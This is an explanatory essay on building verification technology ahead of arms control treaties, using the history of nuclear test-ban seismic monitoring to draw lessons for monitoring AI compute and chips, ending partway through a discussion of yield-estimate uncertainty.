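# Developing verification technology before arms control agreements exist, and what this means for AI compute

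## Verification and why its timing matters

In arms control, verification means judging, from monitoring data and other evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring is only the collection of data. For example, a government might monitor a missile base by photographing it from a satellite, then use the photographs to verify that the other side has no more missiles than a treaty allows. Governments have gained most of their verification experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. More recently, researchers have begun preparing similar checks for artificial intelligence, before any agreement exists that would use them.

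In both arms control and AI compute governance, a verification method can take longer to develop than a treaty takes to negotiate. Developers then have to start before anyone knows what the treaty will limit, and they may well prepare the wrong method.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, divides verification into five parts. The treaty text defines what the parties may and may not do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and try to clear up contradictions. Political leaders evaluate whether any unresolved contradictions amount to a violation and, if they think so, decide how to respond. Woolf calls the evaluation political because some ambiguity nearly always survives the analysis and treaty language does not cover every case. Better equipment can therefore narrow a dispute over a possible violation without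 settling it.

States collect monitoring data in two ways. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other tools that a state uses without the other side's help. Cooperative measures are those the inspected party agrees to, namely data exchanges, installed sensors and on-site inspections. Woolf points out that a state would run its satellites for intelligence purposes even if it had no treaty to check, whereas on-site inspection happens only within a treaty. States therefore have a standing reason to pay for satellites, but much less reason to develop inspection equipment before a treaty exists.

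### Finding violations in time

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says verification is meant to detect violations, deter them, and build confidence by letting honest states show that they are honest. No system achieves any of this with certainty. The handbook judges a system by whether it has a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation while there is still time to act.

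If a hidden missile force would become dangerous two years after work on it began, and the other side would need eighteen months to offset it, monitoring has to reveal it within six months. A system that found every violation, but only after a year, would fail, while one that found most violations within three months might be good enough. More generally, if a violation takes time V to become dangerous and a response takes time R, detection must come within V − R. If R is longer than V, even instant detection comes too late, so the other side needs to see preparations for the violation. UNIDIR recommends looking for preparations in any case, because deterrence does not work on a state willing to be caught.

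Which violations count as significant is a matter of judgment that changes over time. In the 1970s, Woolf writes, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Officials in the 1980s wanted to catch lesser violations too, arguing that tolerating them was politically damaging, though Woolf found the two standards rather similar in practice. Significance also depends on the size of the permitted force. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) compares a 10 percent error in a stock of 4,000 warheads with the same error in a stock of 100. The second error involves far fewer weapons but is more dangerous, since it could upset a balance between small forces. If no warheads were permitted, one or two hidden ones could matter strategically. A method that is good enough for a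 first agreement may therefore be too weak for the next.

### Evidence and secrets

Each party wants to see much of what the other is doing while revealing little about itself. Treaties usually apply the same measures to everyone, so a state that asks for intrusive inspections has to accept them at home. Mayhew and colleagues give the example of data exchanges about weapons. A detailed, current list of weapon locations makes checking efficient, but it would also help an enemy target the weapons. Political scientists have built a theory around this conflict between transparency and security, but designers of verification measures first encounter it as a practical problem.

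A radiation detector might check for a nuclear warhead in a closed container by testing whether certain readings fall within an agreed range. If the range is narrow, a pass gives the inspector clues about the warhead's design, but a wide range might let the host pass the test with some other radioactive object. The usual proposal is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

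Both parties must then trust the measuring equipment. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time, while the host worries that it stores or transmits what it has measured. The inspector's check that the equipment reports truthfully is called authentication, and the host's check that it leaks no secrets is called certification. Neither party can do both checks alone, and each has reason to suspect equipment the other supplied.

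UNIDIR describes cruder ways to protect secrets. Hosts can cover equipment with shrouds or switch off computers during a visit, and treaties can restrict inspectors to certain areas or limit what their instruments record. These measures are cheap and quick to arrange, but the inspector must then find another way to establish that no violation is hidden.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time from starting work on a verification method to having it accepted, installed and working. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (2014) wrote that some of its needs would require years of basic research, a properly funded process for building usable systems, and diplomatic work to make deployment possible. Several of these steps have to happen in order, so extra money may not shorten the lead time by much. For example, a host cannot certify a device that engineers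 are still redesigning, and inspectors cannot train on equipment that the parties have not yet agreed to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some of the research for AI also needs substantial serial time, meaning time for steps that must follow one another, and so must begin early.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), written for the US Congress, warned that limits which look remote may reach serious negotiation sooner than a government expects, and that waiting to complete long-term plans could mean losing the opportunity. Suppose a verification method has a lead time of six years, and a treaty enters into force two years after it is first seriously proposed. To be ready when the treaty takes effect, research has to start four years before the proposal, when there may be no official policy in favor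 of the limit.

A government that starts developing verification technology too late still has options, but fewer of them. It can delay the treaty, narrow its limits to what existing tools can check, or sign it and leave the inspection details for later. According to UNIDIR, deferring the details sometimes makes agreement easier but may put the treaty's implementation at risk. The Office of Technology Assessment expected early research to give governments more choice, partly because a new monitoring technique might let negotiators consider limits they would otherwise have dismissed as impossible to check.

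In 1990, US officials planned for verification needs up to ten years away, but most of the research money went to agreements already on the agenda. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this partly to policy, because officials who oppose a limit do not want to undercut their own position by sponsoring research on how to verify it. The office found this understandable but added that government positions sometimes change.

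A more principled objection is that negotiating verification provisions only makes sense in the context of a given treaty, as Krass (1985) observed in *Verification*. Woolf agrees to the extent that a monitoring system built for one agreement may be of no use for another. On this view, much early research will be wasted. The objection is fair for complete inspection systems, whose design depends heavily on the exact limit. It has less force against developing components such as seals and tags, which can serve several treaties, or against keeping experienced people in the field. Mayhew and colleagues are particularly concerned about the people. As of April 2026, the last nuclear arms treaty between the two largest nuclear powers had expired with nothing to replace it, and they see a risk that negotiators will be less capable when talks resume.

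### What a designer must foresee

Designing a verification method before the treaty exists requires four guesses. One is what rule the method will have to check. UNIDIR explains that a complete ban is usually easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding a single forbidden item proves a violation. Under a limit, inspectors have to count the items and make sure they don't count any of them twice. An instrument that is excellent at recognizing a forbidden object may be of little help with either task.

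How a state would cheat is hard to predict. It might misreport what it does at a known site or build a secret one, and equipment that detects the first may not detect the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organization RAND, proposes a rule of thumb that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater who wants to stay hidden will take the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports from known sites but only 20 percent of secret sites, planners would use the 20 percent figure. The rule is approximate, since a cheater could also combine several small violations. The choice of which scenarios to guard against is also partly political. Woolf notes that assumptions about Russian cheating relaxed as relations with the United States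 improved, and the monitoring provisions changed with them.

The designer must also anticipate which secrets the host will insist on protecting. Even a highly accurate instrument will fail certification if it reveals something the host considers vital, and the host may be reluctant to say what that is.

Finally, a verification method has to work with the equipment already in place when the agreement starts, most of which its owners will have bought years earlier without inspection in mind. If the method depends on a special feature in every device, manufacturers have to add the feature, and then either enough older devices have to go out of use or inspectors have to find another way to monitor them. This adds to the lead time even when the science is finished.

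### Why AI chips are the proposed thing to monitor

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors specialized for the calculations involved. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers and connect them so they can work together on a single job.

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. During training, chips run the model on large amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this many times, often for months. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but serving millions of users can require a great many chips.

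What an inspector would look for depends on the rule. A cap on the size of training runs concerns long jobs on closely connected chips. A rule that developers must test a model before releasing it widely also concerns inference, which an operator can spread over many locations. The same chips can often be used for training or inference, so counting them does not show which one they are doing.

Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggest a practical threshold might be higher, since leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. At that scale, chips have several advantages as a target for monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, points out that the most advanced AI requires them, and that the compute used for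 training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they can do. Large clusters sit in data centers that are hard to hide, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, made about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, take up almost no space, and anyone who has them can copy them. Electricity is easy to measure but has many other uses, so Baker and colleagues argue that accounting for all of it would intrude much further into ordinary life.

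Their approach is to have companies and cloud providers declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for, and then to check that the declarations are true and complete. Finding a data center is easier than determining what its chips are doing, and testing the AI products a company sells would miss any model it keeps to itself. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a given capability needs less hardware each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. It could be used to oversee the most advanced systems for a time, while others prepare defenses.

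Inspections could also give away more with AI than with nuclear weapons, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while one who learned something about a warhead's design would still be a long way from having a warhead.

### Inside the chip or around it

Designers can put monitoring inside the chip or around it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its module that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip. It could record the chip's work for later confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this approach offers the fullest view of what a chip has done. But it requires both sides to trust a component that one company designed and another manufactured, possibly in a rival's territory. Owners might also have to replace chips without sufficiently secure features.

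Equipment around the chip includes meters that record how much power the chips draw and devices that intercept the traffic between them. Its main attraction is that technicians could add some of it to existing data centers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot reveal the internal details of a computation. A device that reads the traffic itself could reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, so using them could still mean waiting for new equipment.

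Nobody knows the lead times with any confidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated features inside chips would take a few years to develop and to spread through enough of the world's compute. The expert estimates it collected for using such hardware for verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. It suggests starting with self-reporting and tamper-resistant records. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need little new technology, though how well these work would depend on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are.

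## 1958–1976: Seismic research ahead of a nuclear test ban

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear weapon tests, largely because fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. A complete ban would have to cover underground tests as well. Rock can trap the radioactive debris of a deep explosion, so other countries may detect only a tremor that looks much like an earthquake.

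Scientists knew very little about such tremors. In September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada and the first underground nuclear test to contain its debris completely. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, notes that Rainier was still the only such test when experts met the following summer to design a monitoring system.

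### The Geneva system

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. Soviet leaders treated the meeting as a formality on the way to a ban, whereas the US government wanted to find out whether compliance with a ban could be verified at all.

Explosions in the air or at sea were fairly easy to detect from their sound waves, radio signals or debris. Underground tests were harder to identify, so they determined how many monitoring posts the system needed. The experts relied on P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which pass through the Earth's interior much as sound passes through air. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward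 first movement would rule out an explosion. Western scientists wanted at least five stations to record this "first motion" for each event, which required a dense network.

Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, supplemented by existing seismic stations. In an early example of an authentication problem, Western delegates refused to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion, because swapping a few wires would make an upward motion appear as a downward one on the record. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then suggested a network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, designed for events of 5 kilotons instead of 1, and both sides accepted.

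*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for US intelligence officers, describes monitoring posts about 1,000 kilometers apart in earthquake regions and 1,700 kilometers apart in quieter parts of the continents. Each post would have about 30 specialists plus support staff, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union. The experts expected this system to identify at least 90 percent of events of 5 kilotons or more, but only a small share of those near 1 kiloton. The Soviets estimated that 20 events a year of 5 kilotons or more would remain unidentified and need inspection, while the Americans estimated 100. The conference did not settle how inspections would be ordered. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

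Scoville came away with the impression that Soviet resistance came from fear of spying. Many members of the US delegation had suspected the Soviets of wanting a system with gaps that would let them test undetected. But Soviet scientists had pressed for sensitivity down to 1 kiloton, and they eventually gave way on control posts, foreign observers aboard sampling flights and the principle of inspection.

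### Hardtack II and the big hole

Formal treaty talks opened on October 31, 1958. That month the United States had conducted another series of tests, Hardtack II, some of them underground. In January its negotiators told the Soviets that the Geneva estimates were too optimistic. They said the system's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than 5, and that there might be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes resembling a given explosion as the experts had thought. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the US delegation at the conference, considered the Hardtack II data much more reliable than those from the Rainier test. But only two of the eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave signals good enough to evaluate the system.

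The Soviets at first refused to discuss the data, saying that the instruments differed from those the conference had specified. They later raised better objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, a logarithmic scale for the size of seismic waves. The Americans had also included readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers away in their average. The Earth's structure weakens P-waves at that distance, so the explosions looked smaller.

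Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists knew that the true number for those two countries was approximately zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes and too insensitive a network, and had misjudged how large a tremor an explosion makes. The formula apparently in use was

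m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. A 5-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of about 5.0, against 4.4 under the older formula. Since strong earthquakes are much rarer than weak ones, far fewer would resemble it.

The Soviet Union had not yet tested underground, so nobody could have measured this directly, but there was a hint. In March 1960, Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that it shook the ground as much as a 5-kiloton explosion would have under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, declined to accept the report without supporting details.

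Latter had already raised a different problem for supporters of a ban. An underground explosion normally crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off inside a large enough cavity, the rock only flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* called the result "a new kind of uncertainty". More data could correct the Hardtack estimates, but the threat from decoupling depended on how large a cavity an opponent could dig in secret.

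The physicist Hans Bethe, who with Latter presented the theory to the Soviets, recalled that they seemed stunned to be suspected of cheating on such a scale. They eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could make it work. American experiments with chemical explosives in cavities then supported the theory, with signals weakened by a factor of less than 300. A cavity for a nuclear test was harder to build. In 1962 the United States planned one for a test of only 100 tons, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity, even though it did not need to hide the digging. Romney nevertheless told Congress in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

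### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve the Geneva system without adding staffed posts. The panel met on January 6 and 7, 1959. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* shows that the Geneva design relied mainly on the direction of a single ground movement. The panel suggested also analyzing the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which it thought could identify at least a quarter of events of 5 kilotons or more as earthquakes. It also proposed increasing the seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 and placing unstaffed stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions.

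Unstaffed stations would have been a large undertaking, with 35 for every main post and equipment costing $10,000 to $30,000 per station, before roads, installation and regular maintenance visits. The January report did not cover decoupling. In March the panel added that setting off an explosion in a cavity could probably reduce its apparent yield about tenfold, far less than Latter feared.

The panel's most lasting recommendation was to fund research, and it outlined spending of about $18 million a year for seismology and new instruments, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Federal spending on seismology rose from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million by 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*.

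In April 1959 officials gave the work to the Defense Department. According to a history commissioned by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested nuclear weapons, bitterly opposed restrictions on testing. The Secretary of Defense assigned the program to ARPA on September 2, 1959. ARPA issued its first work order a month later and announced the program, Project Vela, on May 7, 1960. The first tasks included research on underground detection, trials of Geneva-type stations, on-site inspection techniques and technical support for the negotiators.

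Vela came to have three parts: Vela Uniform dealt with underground tests, Vela Sierra with ground-based detection of tests in the atmosphere and space, and Vela Hotel with satellites. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, thought that supporters of the satellites had badly underestimated their cost, and he dismissed the idea that the Soviets would test behind the moon. Around the end of 1960, the Defense Department approved only a modest satellite program. ARPA's historians think York was wrong about the cost, and they count the satellites among Vela's great successes. Six pairs of satellites went into orbit between 1963 and 1970.

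Vela started almost four years before the 1963 test ban treaty but nearly a year after negotiations began. This order is sometimes blurred in recent calls for an AI program modeled on Vela. In August 1962, before any of the Vela Hotel satellites were in orbit, the United States formally offered a ban that left out underground tests. Tony Tether, a former DARPA director, therefore exaggerated when he told Defense Media Network that the country joined the treaty only because of Vela Hotel. A Pentagon panel judged at the time that monitoring of the atmosphere was already adequate but that tests in outer space would be hard to detect, so the satellites were most important for detecting tests in space.

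Research for a test ban could also look like research for weapons. The Soviets objected that nuclear explosions fired for Vela's seismic experiments might help weapon designers, and the Pentagon did plan to combine some of them with studies of weapons effects. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so the United States postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely and went ahead with the chemical explosions.

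### A worldwide network of seismographs

Arguments over Hardtack II had shown that records were hard to compare when the instruments had not been calibrated to a common standard. Vela paid for a World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, whose stations all recorded ground movement in the same way. *Seismograph Diplomacy*, an account of the network, dates the network's start to 1960 and its first installation to 1961. A year later US teams had installed 52 systems, and by 1964 they had equipped 75 stations. The network eventually grew to about 125 stations, most outside the United States.

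The project moved quickly partly because Washington offered host countries the instruments as a contribution to basic seismology and did not disclose their full surveillance purpose. The stations served both purposes. They recorded earthquakes continuously, and foreign scientists had good reasons of their own to want them. Still, a host that later learned of the surveillance purpose might have felt deceived, and a treaty network could not have worked if its full purpose had been hidden from hosts.

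Richards and Zavales credit the test ban effort with turning seismology, until then the work of a few dozen institutions, into a modern quantitative science. The network's earthquake records supported the theory of plate tectonics, which transformed geology in the 1960s. Because the records are still useful, Ringler, Holland and colleagues (2025) released digital copies through the US Geological Survey in *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans*.

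### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

About ten earthquakes a day send out waves comparable in size to Rainier's, so analysts must first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then calculate the event's location and depth from the times its P-waves reached each station.

Seismologists can identify most seismic events as earthquakes from their location and depth. Nobody can place a bomb 60 kilometers underground, and a nuclear explosion beneath the ocean would send strong sound waves through the water. Seismologists later found that 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above had to be earthquakes because they occurred more than 30 kilometers deep, more than 25 kilometers out to sea, or both.

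These tests are reliable only if analysts know the local rock, because seismic waves travel at different speeds through different parts of the Earth's crust. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion about 350 meters down in New Mexico salt. Analysts who had not corrected for the differences in wave speed placed it about 130 kilometers deep, which would have classed it as an earthquake. The actual site also lay outside the 200-square-kilometer area that the Soviets had proposed to open to inspectors around an event's estimated location. Analysts can correct such errors, but to work out the corrections they need data from earlier events at known places in the same region.

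First motion, the main method in the Geneva system, proved unreliable. P-waves often emerge gradually from background noise, so an analyst cannot tell whether the ground moved up or down first.

A much better method compared two kinds of waves. Body waves, including P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior and typically vibrate about once a second at distant stations. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, with a cycle of around 20 seconds. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong body waves. Seismologists therefore measure a body-wave magnitude, mb, and a surface-wave magnitude, Ms, and look for events whose Ms is unusually low for their mb.

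One American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9, where an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. That gap is unusually wide. In data from Nevada the average difference was 0.8, which still means that the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). By 1971, comparing the two magnitudes appeared to distinguish explosions from earthquakes there below magnitude 4. Smaller explosions may produce surface waves too faint to measure.

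In January 1959, when only preliminary results existed, the Berkner panel recommended studying surface waves. A comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions did not appear until June 1963, six weeks before the final treaty negotiations and too late to influence them.

### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts estimated at about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit some 30 percent of unidentified seismic events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the magnitude limit but wanted politicians to set the number of inspections, and later offered three. Neither side had tested since late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed.

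According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), US and British experts concluded in March 1962 that Western monitoring from outside the Soviet Union could detect about 125 shallow events there a year, down to magnitude 4.75 or slightly less. The Geneva system would detect about 1,000, down to magnitude 3.75, but would not be available much before 1965, seven years after the conference designed it. Detecting more events would not by itself reduce the need for inspections, because analysts would have to explain the additional events too.

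Vela researchers soon used better earthquake records to cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By August they expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified. The United States reduced its demand to 8 to 10 inspections and then, early in 1963, to seven. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not go above three. The Americans also wanted seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered three.

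*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on AI verification, argues that both inspection figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The event counts support this. If inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events had been enough to deter cheating in 1960, the same share of 10 to 15 events would have meant three to five inspections. Washington's figure of seven therefore did not come from seismology, although Washington could partly justify a higher number because it had by then dropped the magnitude limit and would have had to worry about smaller events as well.

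The difference between three and seven inspections a year could matter to a cheater. Suppose there were 12 unidentified events a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would give them a 25 percent chance of visiting the test site, and seven would give them a 58 percent chance. Over four years with one secret test a year, the chance of visiting at least one test site would be about 68 percent with three inspections a year and 97 percent with seven. But a visit would not always yield proof, because inspectors might have to search a wide area for signs of mining and then drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

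In July 1963 the American negotiator Averell Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban and settle for a partial one. He gave up on the full ban within days. On August 5 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The treaty had no verification provisions, because each side expected its own national technical means to be enough. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the failure to ban underground tests to the dispute over inspections. That dispute was the immediate obstacle, but Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if the negotiators had agreed on the number of inspections.

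### What better technology could have changed

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, even though the Geneva network was never built. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, rather than the magnitude 4 its planners had hoped for, which means it could have used signals a tenth the size. If American officials had known this in 1963, they could have defended a smaller number of inspections, and witnesses before Congress could not credibly have warned of hundreds of suspicious earthquakes a year.

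The lead time from the Berkner panel was thus eight to ten years. To be ready for the 1963 negotiations, a program like Vela would have had to start between 1953 and 1955, before any country had contained a nuclear explosion underground. An earlier program could have installed standard seismographs and compared the surface waves of earthquakes with those of chemical explosions, but it could not have measured how Soviet rock transmits the shock of a nuclear test, because the first underground test in the Soviet Union took place in October 1961. Much of the later improvement came from monitoring the tests that the treaty still allowed, of which there were more than 1,500 worldwide over the next three decades.

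Some objections had little to do with seismology. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would spy, and better seismographs could ease that fear only by reducing the number of inspections. In Washington, the physicist Edward Teller opposed even the partial treaty because he wanted to keep testing in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States continue an extensive underground test program, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its monitoring. The monitoring condition gave seismic research a continuing purpose, but the commitment to underground testing required the government to carry out tests that a comprehensive ban would have stopped.

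## 1976–1996: A test-ban monitoring network built before its treaty

The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and for decades nobody knew whether a complete ban would follow. On July 22, 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, as Sweden had proposed, to plan how countries could pool their seismic records to monitor such a ban. The Group worked for most of the next twenty years without a treaty to design for. In practice, it concentrated on detecting and locating seismic events and left each government to decide whether an event had been a nuclear test.

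Any member of the conference could send experts, and other countries could ask to join. Twenty-eight countries attended the Group's thirty-second session in 1991, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Iran and Pakistan. Former leaders of the Group attribute its success partly to its long mandates and its freedom to choose its own leaders. They also credit research institutes in many countries, which contributed most of what the Group needed outside its meetings.

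### Three rehearsals

Under the Group's plan, each country's seismic stations would send data to a national center, which would pass them on to international centers. Analysts there would work out where and when each event occurred and send a bulletin back to every participant. The data came in two forms. Level I data were readings taken from a seismogram, such as the arrival time and size of a wave. Level II data were the recorded waveforms, which took far more capacity to transmit.

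The first large trial ran from October 15 to December 15, 1984, according to *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)* (North and Basham, 1985). About 75 stations in 37 countries took part, mostly sending Level I readings over the weather services' telecommunications network. If two stations' readings conflicted, analysts at the international centers usually had no recording to check. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms as well, and in 1987 the Group agreed to a second test that would include them.

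That test collected 42 days of data between April 22 and June 9, 1991, from 60 stations in 34 countries. It had four international centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. According to the Group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), communications worked well, with format errors in fewer than 2 percent of 36,000 messages. The seismology was less satisfactory. The four centers compared results daily, yet only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. Analysts could not match more than half of the reported wave arrivals to any event, and about a fifth of the arrival reports reached them after the deadline. Bulletins were due after seven days but generally came out a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late.

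About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the bulletins were full of small quarry blasts and rock bursts there, while Africa and South America had thin coverage. Even the larger earthquakes appeared scattered across the map, when they should have lined up along the known edges of tectonic plates. The Group had also not yet studied how well such data could separate explosions from earthquakes, which governments would care about most.

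For its third test, the Group replaced the four international centers with one in Arlington, Virginia, which removed the need to reconcile competing bulletins. The main stations sent waveforms continuously, and a second tier of stations supplied recordings on request. Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996), in *Norway's NDC*, write that the Group decided on this test in 1993, partly to give timely technical information to diplomats, who began negotiating a comprehensive ban in January 1994. Full-scale operation started on January 1, 1995.

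Some countries had seismic stations but lacked the connections to send data to Virginia. *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3* (Mykkeltveit, 1996) describes how Norwegian specialists built those links for several of them. The test then kept running for five years, until February 20, 2000, when the test ban organization's own center in Vienna took over. By then, North and Stead report, the Virginia center had collected data from more than 200 facilities, including many that were not seismic.

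### How a legal test could look illegal

While the Group was rehearsing, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over a much looser limit. In July 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which restricted underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from the spring of 1976. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine's history of the dispute, argues that the final figure owed more to the needs of the US weapons program than to monitoring, since seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits.

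Any explosion that large is easy to detect and identify. The difficulty is measuring its yield. Seismologists first average the body-wave magnitude, m_b, over many stations. They then convert it to a yield using the relation

m_b = a + b log Y

where Y is again the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Both have to come from explosions of known yield, and both depend on the rock.

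In the 1970s the United States had no explosions of known yield at the Soviet test sites. Its formula came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Unusually hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, whereas the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give constants for both sites. For a test exactly at the limit, log 150 = 2.176, so

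Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.176 = 5.683

Kazakhstan: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

Applying the Nevada formula to the Kazakh test gives log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, or about 467 kilotons, so a legal explosion would look three times too large. A different set of constants, from the National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths*, gives a similar apparent yield of about 420 kilotons.

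American seismologists had seen this effect well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States fired an 80-kiloton test called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits seismic waves efficiently. The Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons for the test.

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific advisers unanimously agreed that the formula needed a correction for geology, but they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The government's constants were classified, but with the published ones, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 magnitude units. With only half of that applied,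 a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like about 265 kilotons.

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, presents the correction as a political device for explaining away violations. It adds that within a year the Soviets were again testing at what appeared to be roughly twice the limit. The Longshot result counts against the charge that officials invented the correction to excuse Moscow. A correction only half as large as needed would also make legal explosions near 150 kilotons appear to be roughly twice the limit, as the later tests did.

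During the 1980s the US government repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) concluded the opposite. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could have had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. Random error would push some estimates over the limit if both countries often tested close to it.

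### What a factor of two meant

US officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a true yield of 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, and treated the whole range as an opportunity to cheat.

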